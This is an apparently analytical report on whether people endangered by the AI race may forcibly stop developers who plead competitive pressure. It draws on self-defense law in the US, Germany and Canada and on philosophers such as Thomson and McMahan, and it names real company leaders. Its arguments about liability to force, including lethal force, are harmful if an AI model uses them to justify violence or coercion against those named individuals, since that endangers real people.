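# Whether the Endangered Public May Forcibly Stop AI Developers Who Act Under Duress

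## The question and the terms it needs

The ethics of self-defense asks when people may harm or coerce someone to ward off a danger, and how far they may go. Criminal law also addresses this subject. Most of the literature is about physical attacks and war. Philosophers' disagreements tend to be about attackers who aren't villains, such as someone who attacks by mistake, in a delirium, or because somebody has threatened his family. Some AI developers describe their own position in a way that resembles the last case. They believe that what they are building might kill a great many people, and they keep building it because their rivals do.

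This report calls such a developer a *racer*. If pressure from rivals excuses racers, so that nobody can fairly blame them, must the people they endanger put up with the danger, or may they stop the racers by force? *Force* here means any coercion against a person's will, including legal orders and blockades as well as physical violence, so justifying some force does not by itself justify violence. The usual view in the philosophy and law of self-defense is that people don't have to let someone endanger them just because that person can't help it.

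People at frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable systems, talk openly about the pressure they are under. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. It says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Senior signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

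Amodei had said much the same at Davos earlier in the year. When the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, remarked that he could just slow down, he answered that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology about as fast and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in the same conversation that a slightly slower pace might be good but would take coordination. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME*, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense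 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

None of these people explicitly pleads duress, but "we can't, because the others won't" is roughly the form such a plea would take.

### Blame, rights and limits

A *justification* is a reason that makes an act permissible, all things considered. A passer-by who smashes a car window to get a baby out of the heat has a justification. An *excuse* is a reason not to blame a person for an act that was still wrong. A patient who wakes confused from an anaesthetic and hits a nurse has an excuse. *What Makes Self-Defense Justifiable?* (2019), a legal commentary published by Verdict, gives a test for telling them apart: if we could do it over again, we would try to avoid the excused act, but we would do the justified act on purpose. It classes self-defense as a justification and duress as an excuse.

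*Duress* is pressure from a threat so grave that we blame a person less, or not at all, for giving in to it. For example, a shopkeeper acts under duress when he sets fire to his neighbor's shop because a gang has threatened to kill his children if he refuses.

The shopkeeper acts on a gang's orders, but no rival orders Anthropic or OpenAI to build anything. The pressure comes from competition, because a company that quits would lose ground to the others. In ordinary duress, the person making the threat carries most of the blame and would be the fairest target for the neighbor's force if she could reach him. The AI case has no such person, since each firm puts pressure on the others while suffering it from them. The threatened loss is also different, typically a company's place in the market rather than a child's life, though a racer who fears what an authoritarian state would do with powerful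 AI will put the stakes much higher. The pressure also leaves developers some room to slow down. In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, the company commits to delay as needed for safety when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, and it keeps open the option of pausing in other cases. These differences matter a good deal to whether the plea of duress succeeds, but less to what the public may do if it does.

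A person is *liable* to a harm when he has lost his right not to suffer it, so the harm does not wrong him. For example, a drunk who swings a bottle at someone in a bar is liable to a shove that knocks him down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), revised in September 2026, illustrates liability with a starker case. A man tries to murder another out of jealousy, and the victim can save himself only with a lethal grenade. The victim may use it because the attacker has no right, in the circumstances, against being killed. The attacker therefore has no complaint and no claim to compensation, and he may not fight back. The greater good cannot be what permits the killing, because killing him does not save more lives than it takes.

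A bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side-track, where it kills one workman. On the usual view, the bystander has a *lesser-evil justification*, meaning that the act is permissible because it prevents substantially more harm than it does. A driver who wrecks a stranger's fence to avoid a group of children has the same justification. Because the workman has done nothing and keeps his right not to be killed, a small net gain would not be enough to justify killing him, and many people think that those harmed on such grounds are owed compensation. Force against a racer might be justified because the racer is liable to it, or because so much is at stake that even someone with all his rights intact has to bear it.

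Even against someone who is liable, a defender must satisfy *defensive necessity*, the requirement that no less harmful means would give the same protection. A householder who can end a quarrel by shutting the front door may not punch the visitor instead. (The *necessity defense* is a separate idea, a legal plea that breaking the law prevented a greater harm.) Only means available to the defender count, and their chances of success matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who can either kill his attacker, with a 0.9 chance of surviving, or break the attacker's arm, with a 0.1 chance. Killing still seems necessary in this case, but perhaps would not if breaking the arm gave him a 0.7 chance. Chances of success matter for AI too, because the gentlest ways of slowing a racer, such as petitions and persuasion, may also be among the least likely to work.

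Proportionality comes in two kinds, depending on whether the person harmed is liable because of what they have done. *Narrow proportionality* limits the harm that may be done to someone who is liable. For example, an orchard owner may not break a boy's leg to stop him stealing an apple. *Wide proportionality* limits the harm that may be done to someone who is not liable. A man running from a mugger may knock a passer-by's shopping to the ground, but he may not push her under a bus. The wide limit is much stricter. If a gang is trying to kill an innocent person, killing several of its members to save her seems proportionate, but killing one bystander to save her does not. Shutting down an AI company would engage both limits. The narrow limit applies to the losses of the people who chose to race, and the wide limit applies to the losses of others, such as the cleaners or patients who would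 have had a new medicine sooner.

### The claim and the four questions inside it

On the usual view, people may forcibly resist someone whose attack is merely excused, but not someone whose attack is justified. The neighbor may knock the torch out of the shopkeeper's hand, however sorry she is for him, but she may not fight off a fire crew that pulls down her shed to keep a blaze from reaching the rest of the street. The encyclopedia article *Justification* states the rule for criminal law, where justified attacks "undercut the right to respond with defensive force" and excused ones permit self-defense. The article also grants that the law could instead allow resistance to both kinds of attack, or to neither, so the rule needs an argument to support it. If the rule holds, a racer's plea of duress bears on whether to blame him, but not yet on whether to stop him.

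Getting from that rule to a verdict about AI takes answers to four questions.

1. Is the act wrong? An excuse presupposes that it is, since someone who acts rightly has nothing to excuse. Some people inside the companies think that racing is wrong. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 over its race with OpenAI, wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Others think that their own company's part in the race makes the world safer, which is a claim to be justified.

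2. Does the excuse remove liability? Philosophers disagree about whether a person has to be blameworthy in order to be liable. If so, a complete excuse would give the racer back his rights. The public would not be helpless even then, because it could fall back on a lesser-evil justification, and with everyone's life at risk that is not hard to come by. But it might owe the racer compensation, and on some views the racer would be entitled to resist.

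3. How much force is allowed? Several theorists hold that a partial excuse such as duress lowers the amount of harm to which a person is liable, and others deny it. The danger from AI is also a probability and not a raised fist, and many people contribute to it at once.

4. Who may use the force? In a street attack it is easy to tell the victim from the people who might come to her aid. A catastrophe that kills everyone has no outsiders: the regulator, the foreign government, the company's own engineers and the man with a grievance and a rifle are all potential victims. If being a potential victim were all it took to have a permission to use force, each of them would have it, which is a reason to look hard at what else it takes.

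### Two firms

An invented example helps to keep the answers apart. Firms A and B are both racing, and while both race the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%. If A alone stops, A goes bankrupt and the chance falls only to 8%, because B carries on. If someone makes both stop, it falls to 2%. In a variant B is more careless, and with A out of the way B sets the pace, so that the chance rises to 12% if A alone stops. ("A" is shorthand for the people who decide what A does, since it is people who have excuses and rights against violence.)

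| Who stops | Chance of catastrophe, first case | Chance of catastrophe, variant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 10% |
| A alone | 8% | 12% |
| Both | 2% | 2% |

The figures are made up, but 10% is not far-fetched. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

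In the first case A can choose only between 10% and 8%, because it cannot bring about the 2% by itself. By going on, A adds two percentage points to everybody's chance of dying. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to 160 million expected deaths (the number who would die, multiplied by the added probability). Saving one company from bankruptcy does not come close to outweighing that, so A acts wrongly and has at most an excuse. The excuse has some force, since stopping would ruin A and leave four-fifths of the danger in place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names this predicament after a situation in game theory where each party does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had stopped.

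In the variant, A can make the much stronger claim that its staying in the race makes everyone safer. Real developers make this claim more often than they plead helplessness. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the world could become "less safe", with the least careful firms setting the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) combines the two kinds of plea, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" sounds like an excuse, while "undesirable" is a claim to be in the right. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build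 AI safely, which suggests he thinks the company has a choice.

Even on the variant's own numbers, the claim may fail, because the net figure combines a reduction in danger with an increase. Suppose that while both firms race, A's systems account for 4 of the 10 points of danger and B's for the other 6, and that B's share would rise to 12 if A left. By staying in, A removes 6 points of danger and creates 4, and 6 is not obviously *substantially* more than 4. In one way, though, A's case is easier than the trolley bystander's, because the same eight billion people bear the added risk and benefit from the reduction, and each of them comes out ahead, whereas the workman dies for the sake of other people.

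If the public uses force against only A, everyone is safer in the first case but in more danger in the variant. Using force against both firms lowers the risk from 10% to 2% in both cases.

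## What the law allows against an attacker who has an excuse

Lawmakers usually let people defend themselves against *unlawful* force, and they define "unlawful" to include force used by an attacker who has an excuse. Criminal codes seldom address resistance to excused attackers separately.

### The American rule

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) shows the method clearly. The Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, adopted it as a model statute in 1962. It has no legal force of its own, but according to the Institute's director, it had influenced new criminal codes in thirty-four states by 1983.

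Under section 3.04, a person may use force when she believes it immediately necessary to protect herself against someone's "unlawful force" on "the present occasion". Section 3.11(1) defines unlawful force as force that she hasn't consented to and that is a crime or a tort (a civil wrong), or would be one if the attacker did not have a defense "not amounting to a privilege to use the force". The drafters give as examples the absence of intent, negligence or mental capacity, duress, youth, and diplomatic status. Pennsylvania and New Jersey have enacted the definition almost word for word (*Pennsylvania Crimes Code*; FindLaw's copy of the New Jersey statute).

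A diplomat who punches a waiter may escape prosecution because of diplomatic immunity, even if he has no excuse, but the waiter may still defend himself. The right to self-defense depends on whether the attacker had a right to use the force, and immunity doesn't give him that right.

Suppose a gang tells a shopkeeper that it will kill his son unless he stabs his neighbor. Section 2.09 gives him a defense of duress if "a person of reasonable firmness" in his situation could not have resisted the threat, and a jury might well acquit him. But section 3.11(1) lists duress among the defenses that leave an attack unlawful, so the neighbor may fight back. She may use deadly force if she believes she needs it to avoid death or serious injury and knows of no completely safe retreat. Section 3.05 allows a passer-by to defend her on much the same terms. The shopkeeper can't claim self-defense against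 her, because her force is lawful.

The answer is less clear if the gang orders him to burn down her empty shop instead. Section 3.02, the "choice of evils" defense, *justifies* a crime that avoids a greater harm, and a boy's life matters more than a shop. Section 2.09(4) preserves this defense for people who act under duress. So the shopkeeper might be justified as well as excused, and the neighbor might have no right to knock the torch out of his hand. The drafters did not define "privilege", so the text leaves some doubt about whether she may stop him.

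None of this would help someone who attacked an AI company today. Training a risky model is not in itself a crime in the United States, and it is hard to describe as force on the present occasion. Section 3.09(1) also denies the defense to anyone whose mistake about the criminal law leads him to think the conduct he is resisting is unlawful. A racing developer's legal plea of duress would fail too, because a rival's faster progress is not a threat of unlawful force. The principle that carries over to the AI case is that even a complete excuse leaves the victim's right of defense in place.

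### Germany: resist, but hold back

Section 32 of the German Criminal Code, as translated on the University of Nottingham's *Self-defence* page, permits any defensive action necessary to avert an "imminent unlawful attack" on oneself or another. Two other sections determine whether an attack under pressure is unlawful. They are quoted here from *German Criminal Code*, the translation on the government's website, Gesetze im Internet. Under section 34, a person who acts to avert a danger does not act unlawfully if the interest he protects "substantially outweighs" the one he harms. Under section 35, a person who commits "an unlawful act" to save himself, a relative or someone close to him from a danger to life, limb or liberty acts "without guilt".

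An act excused under section 35 therefore remains unlawful, and the victim may resist it under section 32. An act under section 34 is lawful, so section 32 doesn't apply. People also can't claim the section 35 excuse if they could be expected to accept the danger, in particular because they caused it. Companies that helped to start the AI race might therefore be unable to claim it.

According to Funk, in *What U.S. Law Reformers Can Learn From Germany's Value-Explicit Approach...*, German courts allow self-defense against children, drunks, the insane and people acting on a mistake, but they ask more of the defender than when the attacker is to blame. This difference stems from the two purposes that most German scholars give to self-defense, protecting the individual and upholding the legal order. The second purpose is associated with a nineteenth-century maxim that right need not yield to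 wrong. Applying that principle in 1920, the highest German court held that a farmer had acted within his rights when he shot and badly injured a thief who was running away with some fruit. Courts today would not allow such grossly disproportionate force.

An insane attacker with a knife threatens his victim as much as a murderer does, but he doesn't defy the legal order in the same way. Because defending the legal order is then a weaker reason for using force, the defender has to retreat if he can. If he can't, he may have to accept a slight injury before using force, though Funk says the law doesn't require him to take a serious beating. A minority of scholars would allow self-defense only against culpable attackers. Others would require at least negligence, and would judge force against a careful, blameless attacker by section 34's weighing of interests.

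A coerced attacker does not clearly belong among these innocents, since he knows what he is doing and chooses to do it. If the German limits did cover racers, they would restrain the public only a little, because nobody can retreat from a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the two percentage points that firm A adds to everybody's chance of dying are not a slight injury. But the limits would give the public a reason to try a gentler measure first, even one somewhat less certain to work.

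### Canada: pressure without a gangster

The racers face pressure from circumstances rather than threats from a gang, and the law often treats the two separately. Finkelstein's *Duress* explains that American courts generally require an actual threat for duress and leave other dangers, such as a fierce dog or a likely avalanche, to the defense of necessity. On that division, the racers' plea looks more like necessity. Necessity is a justification under the Model Penal Code, which calls it "choice of evils", but an excuse in Canada.

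The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Perka v The Queen* (also cited as *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson*). Smugglers were taking marijuana from Colombia to Alaska when their ship developed mechanical trouble in bad weather and ran aground on the Canadian coast. The captain feared it would capsize and had the cargo unloaded. Prosecutors charged the crew with importing the drug into Canada, and a jury acquitted them.

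Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, held that necessity excuses an act but does not make it right. He reasoned that the law cannot expect people to obey it in emergencies when normal human instincts push them so strongly to break it, so "praise is indeed not bestowed, but pardon is" (quoted in Roach, *Self-Defence, Necessity, and Duress*). The smugglers could raise the defense even though they were already engaged in a crime. But the Court upheld an order for a new trial, finding that the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury that the defense fails if the accused had a reasonable legal alternative.

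Nobody had tried to stop the smugglers by force, so the judges didn't have to decide what a resister could have done. But they removed an obstacle to resistance by calling necessity an excuse, because someone driven by an emergency to endanger others can't claim that the law approves of what he is doing.

The defense is also narrow. A later decision from the Courts of Nova Scotia lists among the defense's conditions imminent peril and no reasonable opportunity to act lawfully. Firm A could lawfully go out of business, so it would have to argue that bankruptcy is not a *reasonable* alternative.

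### Can both sides be in the right?

Dickson drew on George Fletcher, an American scholar who did much to bring German thinking about self-defense into English. *Necessity as a Justification*, a critique of the *Perka* decision, notes that both the majority opinion and Justice Bertha Wilson's separate opinion used Fletcher's division of defenses into justifications and excuses.

Fletcher's "Proportionality and the Psychotic Aggressor" (1973) is about a man trapped in an elevator with a companion who goes berserk and attacks him. He can save himself only by killing the companion. Most people think he may, but it is hard to say why. Killing the attacker isn't the lesser evil, since one person dies either way and the attacker isn't to blame. If the defender merely had an excuse, it would be hard to explain why a stranger may help him. Fletcher's answer, drawn from German law, was that the attack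 invades the victim's autonomy, and he may repel it whether or not the attacker could help attacking. According to Finkelstein's *Self-Defense as a Rational Excuse* (1996), Fletcher later argued that the other rules of self-defense follow from its being a justification. On this account, the attack has to be unlawful because the defender must be acting by right.

This theory fits well with the claim that two people in a fight cannot both be justified, which Funk calls the *incompatibility thesis*. If the neighbor is justified in fighting off the shopkeeper, the shopkeeper has to put up with her force. If his attack were also justified, she would have to put up with his force too, and each would be both entitled to continue and obliged to give way. German courts avoid this result by refusing to allow self-defense against self-defense.

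The argument assumes that nobody may interfere with a justified act. Finkelstein points out that criminal lawyers call conduct "justified" when the law encourages it, but in ordinary speech and to most moral philosophers the word means only that the conduct is permissible. One permissible act can interfere with another. Two train passengers may both go for the last empty seat, and neither has to give way. So if a justification only makes an act permissible, the assumption needs more support, and philosophers have described justified attackers whom their victims seem free to fight. A racer who claims to be justified and wants the public to stand aside needs the assumption, but the public's case against an *excused* racer doesn't depend on it.

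Kent Greenawalt, who led the revision of the Model Penal Code's official commentaries, raised a different objection in "The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse" (1984). He thought the border between justification and excuse too unclear for lawyers to classify every defense as one or the other. Suppose two plainclothes police officers each reasonably mistake the other for a gunman and draw their weapons. Greenawalt held that a reasonable belief is enough for justification, so both officers would be justified. Under section 3.04, justification also depends on what each officer believes, so the incompatibility thesis is not strictly true of the Code. Canadian necessity is also hard to classify, because it counts as an excuse but requires the accused to have acted proportionately. *Necessity and Death* describes it as a blend of excusing and justificatory conditions.

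Fletcher replied that someone who wrongly believes he is under attack has only "putative" self-defense, which is an excuse. Paul Robinson, another criminal law theorist, likewise held that justification depends on what a person actually does, not on his reasons. Under German law, justification also depends on the actual facts. This restores a clear line between justification and excuse, but people caught up in events may be unable to tell which side of it they are on. An AI developer who reasonably but wrongly believes that his company makes the race safer is justified on Greenawalt's view but only excused on Fletcher's. Because his claim is about probabilities, no one may know for years, if ever, whether he was wrong.

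The line between justification and excuse can be blurred in some cases but clear in others. A man who stabs a woman because a gang told him to, knowing that she has done nothing, has made no mistake about the facts. His defense is an excuse unless duress itself is a justification.

### Does duress excuse or justify?

Several authorities have thought that duress justifies the coerced act. Finkelstein cites Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott, whose textbook explains duress as a choice of the lesser evil, and the English scholar Glanville Williams, who regarded it as a type of necessity. Their account works well for a taxi driver whom an armed passenger forces to drive to a bank robbery, but poorly for the shopkeeper who stabs his neighbor to save his son, because he kills one person to save one. Section 2.09 does not require the coerced person to do less harm than he avoids.

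Peter Westen and James Mangiafico defended the justification view at length in "The Criminal Defense of Duress: A Justification, Not an Excuse" (2003). The view can be defended without adding up harms. If a person of reasonable firmness would have given in, the coerced person has met the law's standard, and it is odd to say that he acted wrongly.

Kyron Huigens answered them in "Duress Is Not a Justification" (2004). A natural reply is that the standard of reasonable firmness measures what the state may demand on pain of punishment, and people can do wrong without falling below it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* supports this reading, since it bases the defense on the idea that criminal law shouldn't condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. Finkelstein also treats duress as an excuse. She argues that the coerced person is responsible for a bad act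 but should not be punished, because the act comes from traits we approve of, such as loyalty and prudence. This seems the better view, since a father's loyalty to his son helps explain why he stabbed the neighbor but gives her no reason to let him do it.

German scholars have had a similar dispute about coerced acts that do prevent the greater harm, such as burning the empty shop. Most hold that even these acts are only excused, not justified, according to Bozbayindir (2011), in *Der Nötigungsnotstand im deutschen Recht mit einem Exkurs zum türkischen Recht*, a study of duress in German and Turkish law. They argue that the coerced person takes the side of wrong by acting as an extension of the gang, and that the gang could have ordered any crime, whereas a natural danger leaves only a few ways of escape. They also argue that if the coerced act were justified, the victim could defend herself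 only against the people giving the orders, who are often out of reach.

The argument from the victim calls duress an excuse because she must be free to resist, so it would be circular to infer her freedom to resist from the fact that duress is an excuse. Her right needs independent support, such as Fletcher's appeal to autonomy. Racers have no gang coercing them, so the worry about unreachable wrongdoers is even more serious in their case, while the point about becoming a wrongdoer's instrument applies less well.

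The table shows what each reading means for the neighbor.

| Reading of duress | The shopkeeper attacks her with a knife | He sets fire to her empty shop |
|---|---|---|
| It only ever excuses | She may resist | She may resist |
| It excuses, but the act is also justified if it prevents a greater harm; nobody may resist a justified act | She may resist | She may not resist |
| It justifies whenever a reasonably firm person would give in; nobody may resist a justified act | She may not resist | She may not resist |
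| It justifies in the same cases, but people may resist some justified acts | She may resist | She may be able to resist |

It is hard to believe that the neighbor must let herself be stabbed. So anyone who thinks that duress justifies the knife attack has a strong reason to reject the incompatibility thesis, and without that thesis the neighbor may fight back. She has no right to resist only if duress justifies the attack and the incompatibility thesis is also true, which is the least plausible reading.

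Firm A is like the man with the knife when staying in the race adds two percentage points to everyone's risk, because it does far more harm than it avoids. In the variant where A's departure would leave the more careless firm B to set the pace, A is more like the man setting fire to the empty shop. It can claim to be preventing something worse, and pointing out that duress is only an excuse doesn't answer that claim.

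## Thomson on resisting people who threaten without fault

The law lets the neighbor fight off the shopkeeper, but a legal rule doesn't explain why she may. In *Self-Defense*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) offered an explanation that most later writers either build on or attack. She argued that a person who will otherwise violate your right not to be killed has, for the moment, no such right against you, whether or not he is to blame.

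### Two drivers and a falling man

Thomson imagines a woman standing in a meadow. A truck is heading for her and turns whenever she does. The driver has hated her for years. She can't outrun him, but she has an antitank gun. Thomson holds that she may blow up the truck with the driver in it, and that she needs no excuse because she does nothing wrong. If she could stop him just by waving the gun and shouting, she would have to do that instead.

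Now suppose that the driver has nothing against her, but a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks that the woman may still fire. Thomson finds no way in which the first driver's fault could matter. The first driver need not be the worse man, since the drugged driver is blameless only for this attack and may otherwise be a scoundrel. Perhaps the first driver deserves punishment, but it isn't a private person's job to punish him, and if desert were the reason for shooting, the woman could shoot him even when she didn't need to defend herself.

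Thomson allows that fault may matter for some harms less serious than death or blindness. Perhaps a victim may kill a villain to save her left foot, but may not kill a blameless attacker to save it. She may kill an attacker who would otherwise kill or blind her, whether or not he is at fault, but she may not kill one who would only take her hat, even if he is at fault.

In a third example, a man is eating lunch in a cliff-top park when a villain pushes him over the edge. He falls toward a woman sunbathing on her deck. If he lands on her, he will live and she will die. She has just enough time to shift her awning, which would send him past the deck to his death on the road below. Thomson thinks she may do it, though he isn't attacking her or doing anything at all. The case derives from one of Robert Nozick's, in which a victim at the bottom of a well can vaporize a falling person with a ray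 gun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people find it implausibly restrictive to forbid killing in such a case.

Thomson contrasts these cases with others in which the victim may not save herself. She may not turn a runaway trolley onto a man standing on another track. She may not shoot a heavy man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. If a gunman is chasing her and her only escape is over a bridge that holds one person, she may not rush onto it and topple the man already on it. These men are bystanders, and none of them is going to kill her.

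Once the woman in the meadow takes aim at the driver who hates her, she will kill him unless he shoots first. Thomson thinks it obvious that he still may not shoot her. So people may not kill just anyone who will otherwise kill them, and the explanation of why she may kill him has to include something that is true of him and not of her.

### The argument from rights

Thomson's explanation can be set out in four steps.

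1. The woman has a right that the driver not kill her.
2. If he kills her, he will violate that right.
3. He will kill her unless she kills him.
4. So, in these circumstances, he has no right that she not kill him, and she may do it.

Few people would object to any of this in the case of the driver who hates her. Many would object to step 2 in the case of the drugged driver, because violating someone's rights sounds like something only a guilty person can do. Thomson replies that it is hard to believe morality permits the drugged driver to run the woman down. He has a complete excuse, but having an excuse means having done something one was not permitted to do. If he isn't permitted to kill her, she has a claim against him that he not do it, and he will violate that claim, however blamelessly. Thomson's argument requires only that the driver lack the right, and she avoids relying on the word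 "forfeit" because some people think it implies fault.

Thomson argues more generally that a person can be at fault for a permissible act, or do wrong without being at fault. Suppose a man who wants his sick wife dead buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. He is permitted to give it to her, since she needs it to live, though he would be gravely at fault in doing so. The drugged driver is the reverse case, since he does wrong without being at fault.

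The same steps explain why neither driver may fight back, since the woman still has the right that the drivers have lost. Thomson thinks they also explain why a stranger may help her. The steps also limit how much force is allowed, because some rights are more stringent than others. A man who is about to violate someone's right to her hat doesn't lose his right to life.

Thomson also points out that people who think a blameless person can't violate rights tend to conclude that killing him is merely excusable, and she counts this as support for her account. But it only suggests that she has found what the disagreement is about, not that she is right.

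### The shopkeeper and firm A

None of Thomson's examples involves duress, but her argument can be applied to the shopkeeper who must stab his neighbor or lose his son. One might doubt that the neighbor still has a right that he not kill her. The gang's threat could remove that right only if a danger to one person could cancel the rights of another, and the bystander cases show that it can't. The man on the bridge keeps his right not to be killed even though the woman fleeing the gunman will die if she can't cross. The neighbor is likewise a bystander to the danger facing the shopkeeper's son. Thomson comes close to saying this when she remarks that someone may have an excuse for a wrongful act that saves his child's life. So the shopkeeper will violate his neighbor's right if he stabs her. If she has no gentler way to stop him, she may kill him, and he may not defend himself against her.

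AI developers in a race face market pressure rather than a gang's threats, but on Thomson's view this difference matters little. She holds that it doesn't matter whether a villain pushed the man off the cliff or the wind blew him off. So if the neighbor keeps the right to resist someone acting under a gang's threat, the public also keeps its right to resist developers acting under market pressure.

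Step 3 is harder to defend because Firm A will not certainly kill anyone. In the first case it adds two percentage points to everybody's chance of dying, and Thomson expressly leaves open what people may do about a harm that is only probable. The argument therefore needs the further premise that people have a right not to be exposed by others to a serious risk of death without justification. This is plausible, since few people would let a stranger play Russian roulette on them because the chamber would probably be empty. If people have this right, Firm A is already violating it, and those who run the firm have no right against the force needed to stop them, up to a limit set by how stringent the right is.

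It would be rash to read a permission to kill into that. But a legal order to stop training a model costs A's directors far less than their lives, and if the argument is sound they can't object to the order merely because their rivals left them little choice. (In the variant, where A's departure would make the race more dangerous, they can object on other grounds, by claiming that what they are doing is permissible.)

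### Is the falling man a bystander?

The best-known objection to Thomson concerns the man falling from the cliff. Michael Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, argued that killing such a person is as wrong as killing a bystander. *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (2013) restates his main argument. In the first case, a runaway trolley will run you over unless you destroy it with a grenade, but the blast will also kill an innocent person lying beside the track. Otsuka thinks you may not throw the grenade. He thinks you also may not throw it if the person is trapped inside the trolley, because moving him a few feet should make no moral difference. In the last case, there is no trolley, and the person's own body is hurtling toward you. If you may not blow up the trolley with him in it, Otsuka doesn't see how you could be permitted to vaporize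 him now.

In the same year, Jeff McMahan independently argued that there is no significant moral difference between a bystander and a blameless threatener such as the falling man. He also objected to step 2 of Thomson's argument. On Thomson's own theory, having a right means that other people are under a moral constraint. *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (McMahan 1994) points out that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't be under a constraint, so neither can violate a right. But a man thrown off a cliff has no more control over where he lands than a boulder does, and an attacker who is out of his mind may be no more of a moral agent than the tiger.

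Thomson argued that things can kill without acting. If a piano falls off a roof onto Alfred and he dies, we can correctly say that the piano killed him. This example supports step 3 but not step 2, since nobody thinks the piano violated Alfred's rights.

McMahan also accuses Thomson of begging the question. A martial arts expert who can easily disarm a man with a knife may not shoot him, but a weaker victim may, so on Thomson's view whether the attacker has a right not to be killed depends on how well his victim can fight. McMahan suspects that Thomson first decides whom we may kill and then declares that they have no right against it. The charge seems partly fair, because how much an attacker loses depends on the rules of necessity and proportionality, which her theory doesn't supply. But steps 1 and 2 do explain why a threatener loses anything at all, while a bystander doesn't. Ford, in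 *Rights-Based Justifications for Self-Defense*, defends a modified version in which the two differ because the threatener fails to keep a moral obligation not to pose a deadly threat. This raises the question of whether someone in free fall can fail to keep an obligation.

### Frowe's reply

In *Defensive Killing* (2014), which McMahan (2018) examines at length in *Nonresponsible Killers*, Helen Frowe argues that the victim may kill the falling person. She begins with how the victim would be killing. Someone who shoots the heavy man on the footbridge is using him and could not be saved if he vanished, whereas someone who vaporizes a falling person isn't using that person and would be delighted if they vanished. Frowe thinks it is harder to justify killing people to use them than killing them to remove a danger they pose.

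McMahan answers that this doesn't cover every case. The woman fleeing the gunman would also be delighted if the man on the narrow bridge vanished, but she may not topple him. Frowe agrees that toppling him is impermissible, so she needs another way to distinguish a person who is merely in the way from a person who is about to kill. She distinguishes them by the burdens each has a duty to bear. If a falling person could steer away from the victim but would break her leg doing so, she would have to steer away. Frowe thinks that people must accept greater burdens to avoid killing someone themselves than to avoid endangering someone less directly. When the falling person can't steer, others may enforce her duty for her.

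This duty doesn't require someone to give up her life if she never meant to threaten anyone, so Frowe adds a lesser-evil justification for the harm beyond what the duty covers. Suppose, for illustration, that death is a harm of 100 and the falling person has a duty to bear 80. Killing her then imposes only 20 more than she owed, much less than the 100 the victim would otherwise suffer.

McMahan rejects the figure of 80. He argues that a person who can't steer isn't failing in any duty, and that nobody can enforce a duty she doesn't have. At most, she owes what an uninvolved passer-by would owe to save a life. If that is 10, the remaining 90 is not substantially less than 100, and the justification fails. He also imagines that the falling person has already landed, unhurt, and has fatally damaged one of the victim's organs. A surgeon could save the victim by taking the same organ from the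 person who fell, which would kill her. Most people would forbid this, including Frowe, who would have let the surgeon vaporize her a few moments earlier. McMahan doubts that a few moments can matter so much, though he admits that many people would stand by both judgments.

Frowe's idea of an enforceable duty is least convincing for people who have no control over the danger they pose. Even McMahan accepts that people who have control become liable to defensive force if they wrongly refuse to bear the burden of avoiding the harm.

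### Quong's alternative

On Jonathan Quong's view, which Otsuka discusses, the victim may give her life special weight because it is her own. She has this *agent-relative permission* even if using it infringes the rights of a falling person who has forfeited none.

Thomson had rejected an earlier proposal of this kind. If what matters is that my own life is at risk, she asked, why may I not eat a baby when I am starving in a dungeon? Quong answers that the permission doesn't extend to using another person's body, or a space to which that person has a rightful claim. This rules out eating the baby, and it rules out escaping a train by crushing a man who has taken shelter in an alcove beside the subway track. It doesn't rule out vaporizing a falling person, because that uses neither her body nor her space.

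Otsuka doubts that reaching a public alcove first gives anyone such a strong claim to it. He thinks two shipwrecked people who see one life preserver should toss a coin for it. But he is reluctant to say that you could crush the man in the alcove even if you had won a toss for it. Otsuka concludes that the man's right over himself protects him, and that the falling person has the same right.

Both sides can also have this permission. If a careful driver loses control of her car through bad luck, Quong thinks that she and the pedestrian in its path may each defend themselves. If the public had only this shared permission against A's directors, the directors might be allowed to fight back. But Quong holds that people can become liable when they treat others as if they had no rights against harm. He thinks the careful driver is not liable because the benefits of traffic justify the risk she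 imposes. A has no such justification in the first case.

In *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, Lang also focuses on the victim rather than the attacker. He argues that the victim may defend herself more because she is not liable than because the attacker is, and he extends this argument to threateners who bear no responsibility.

### Hereth's pacifism

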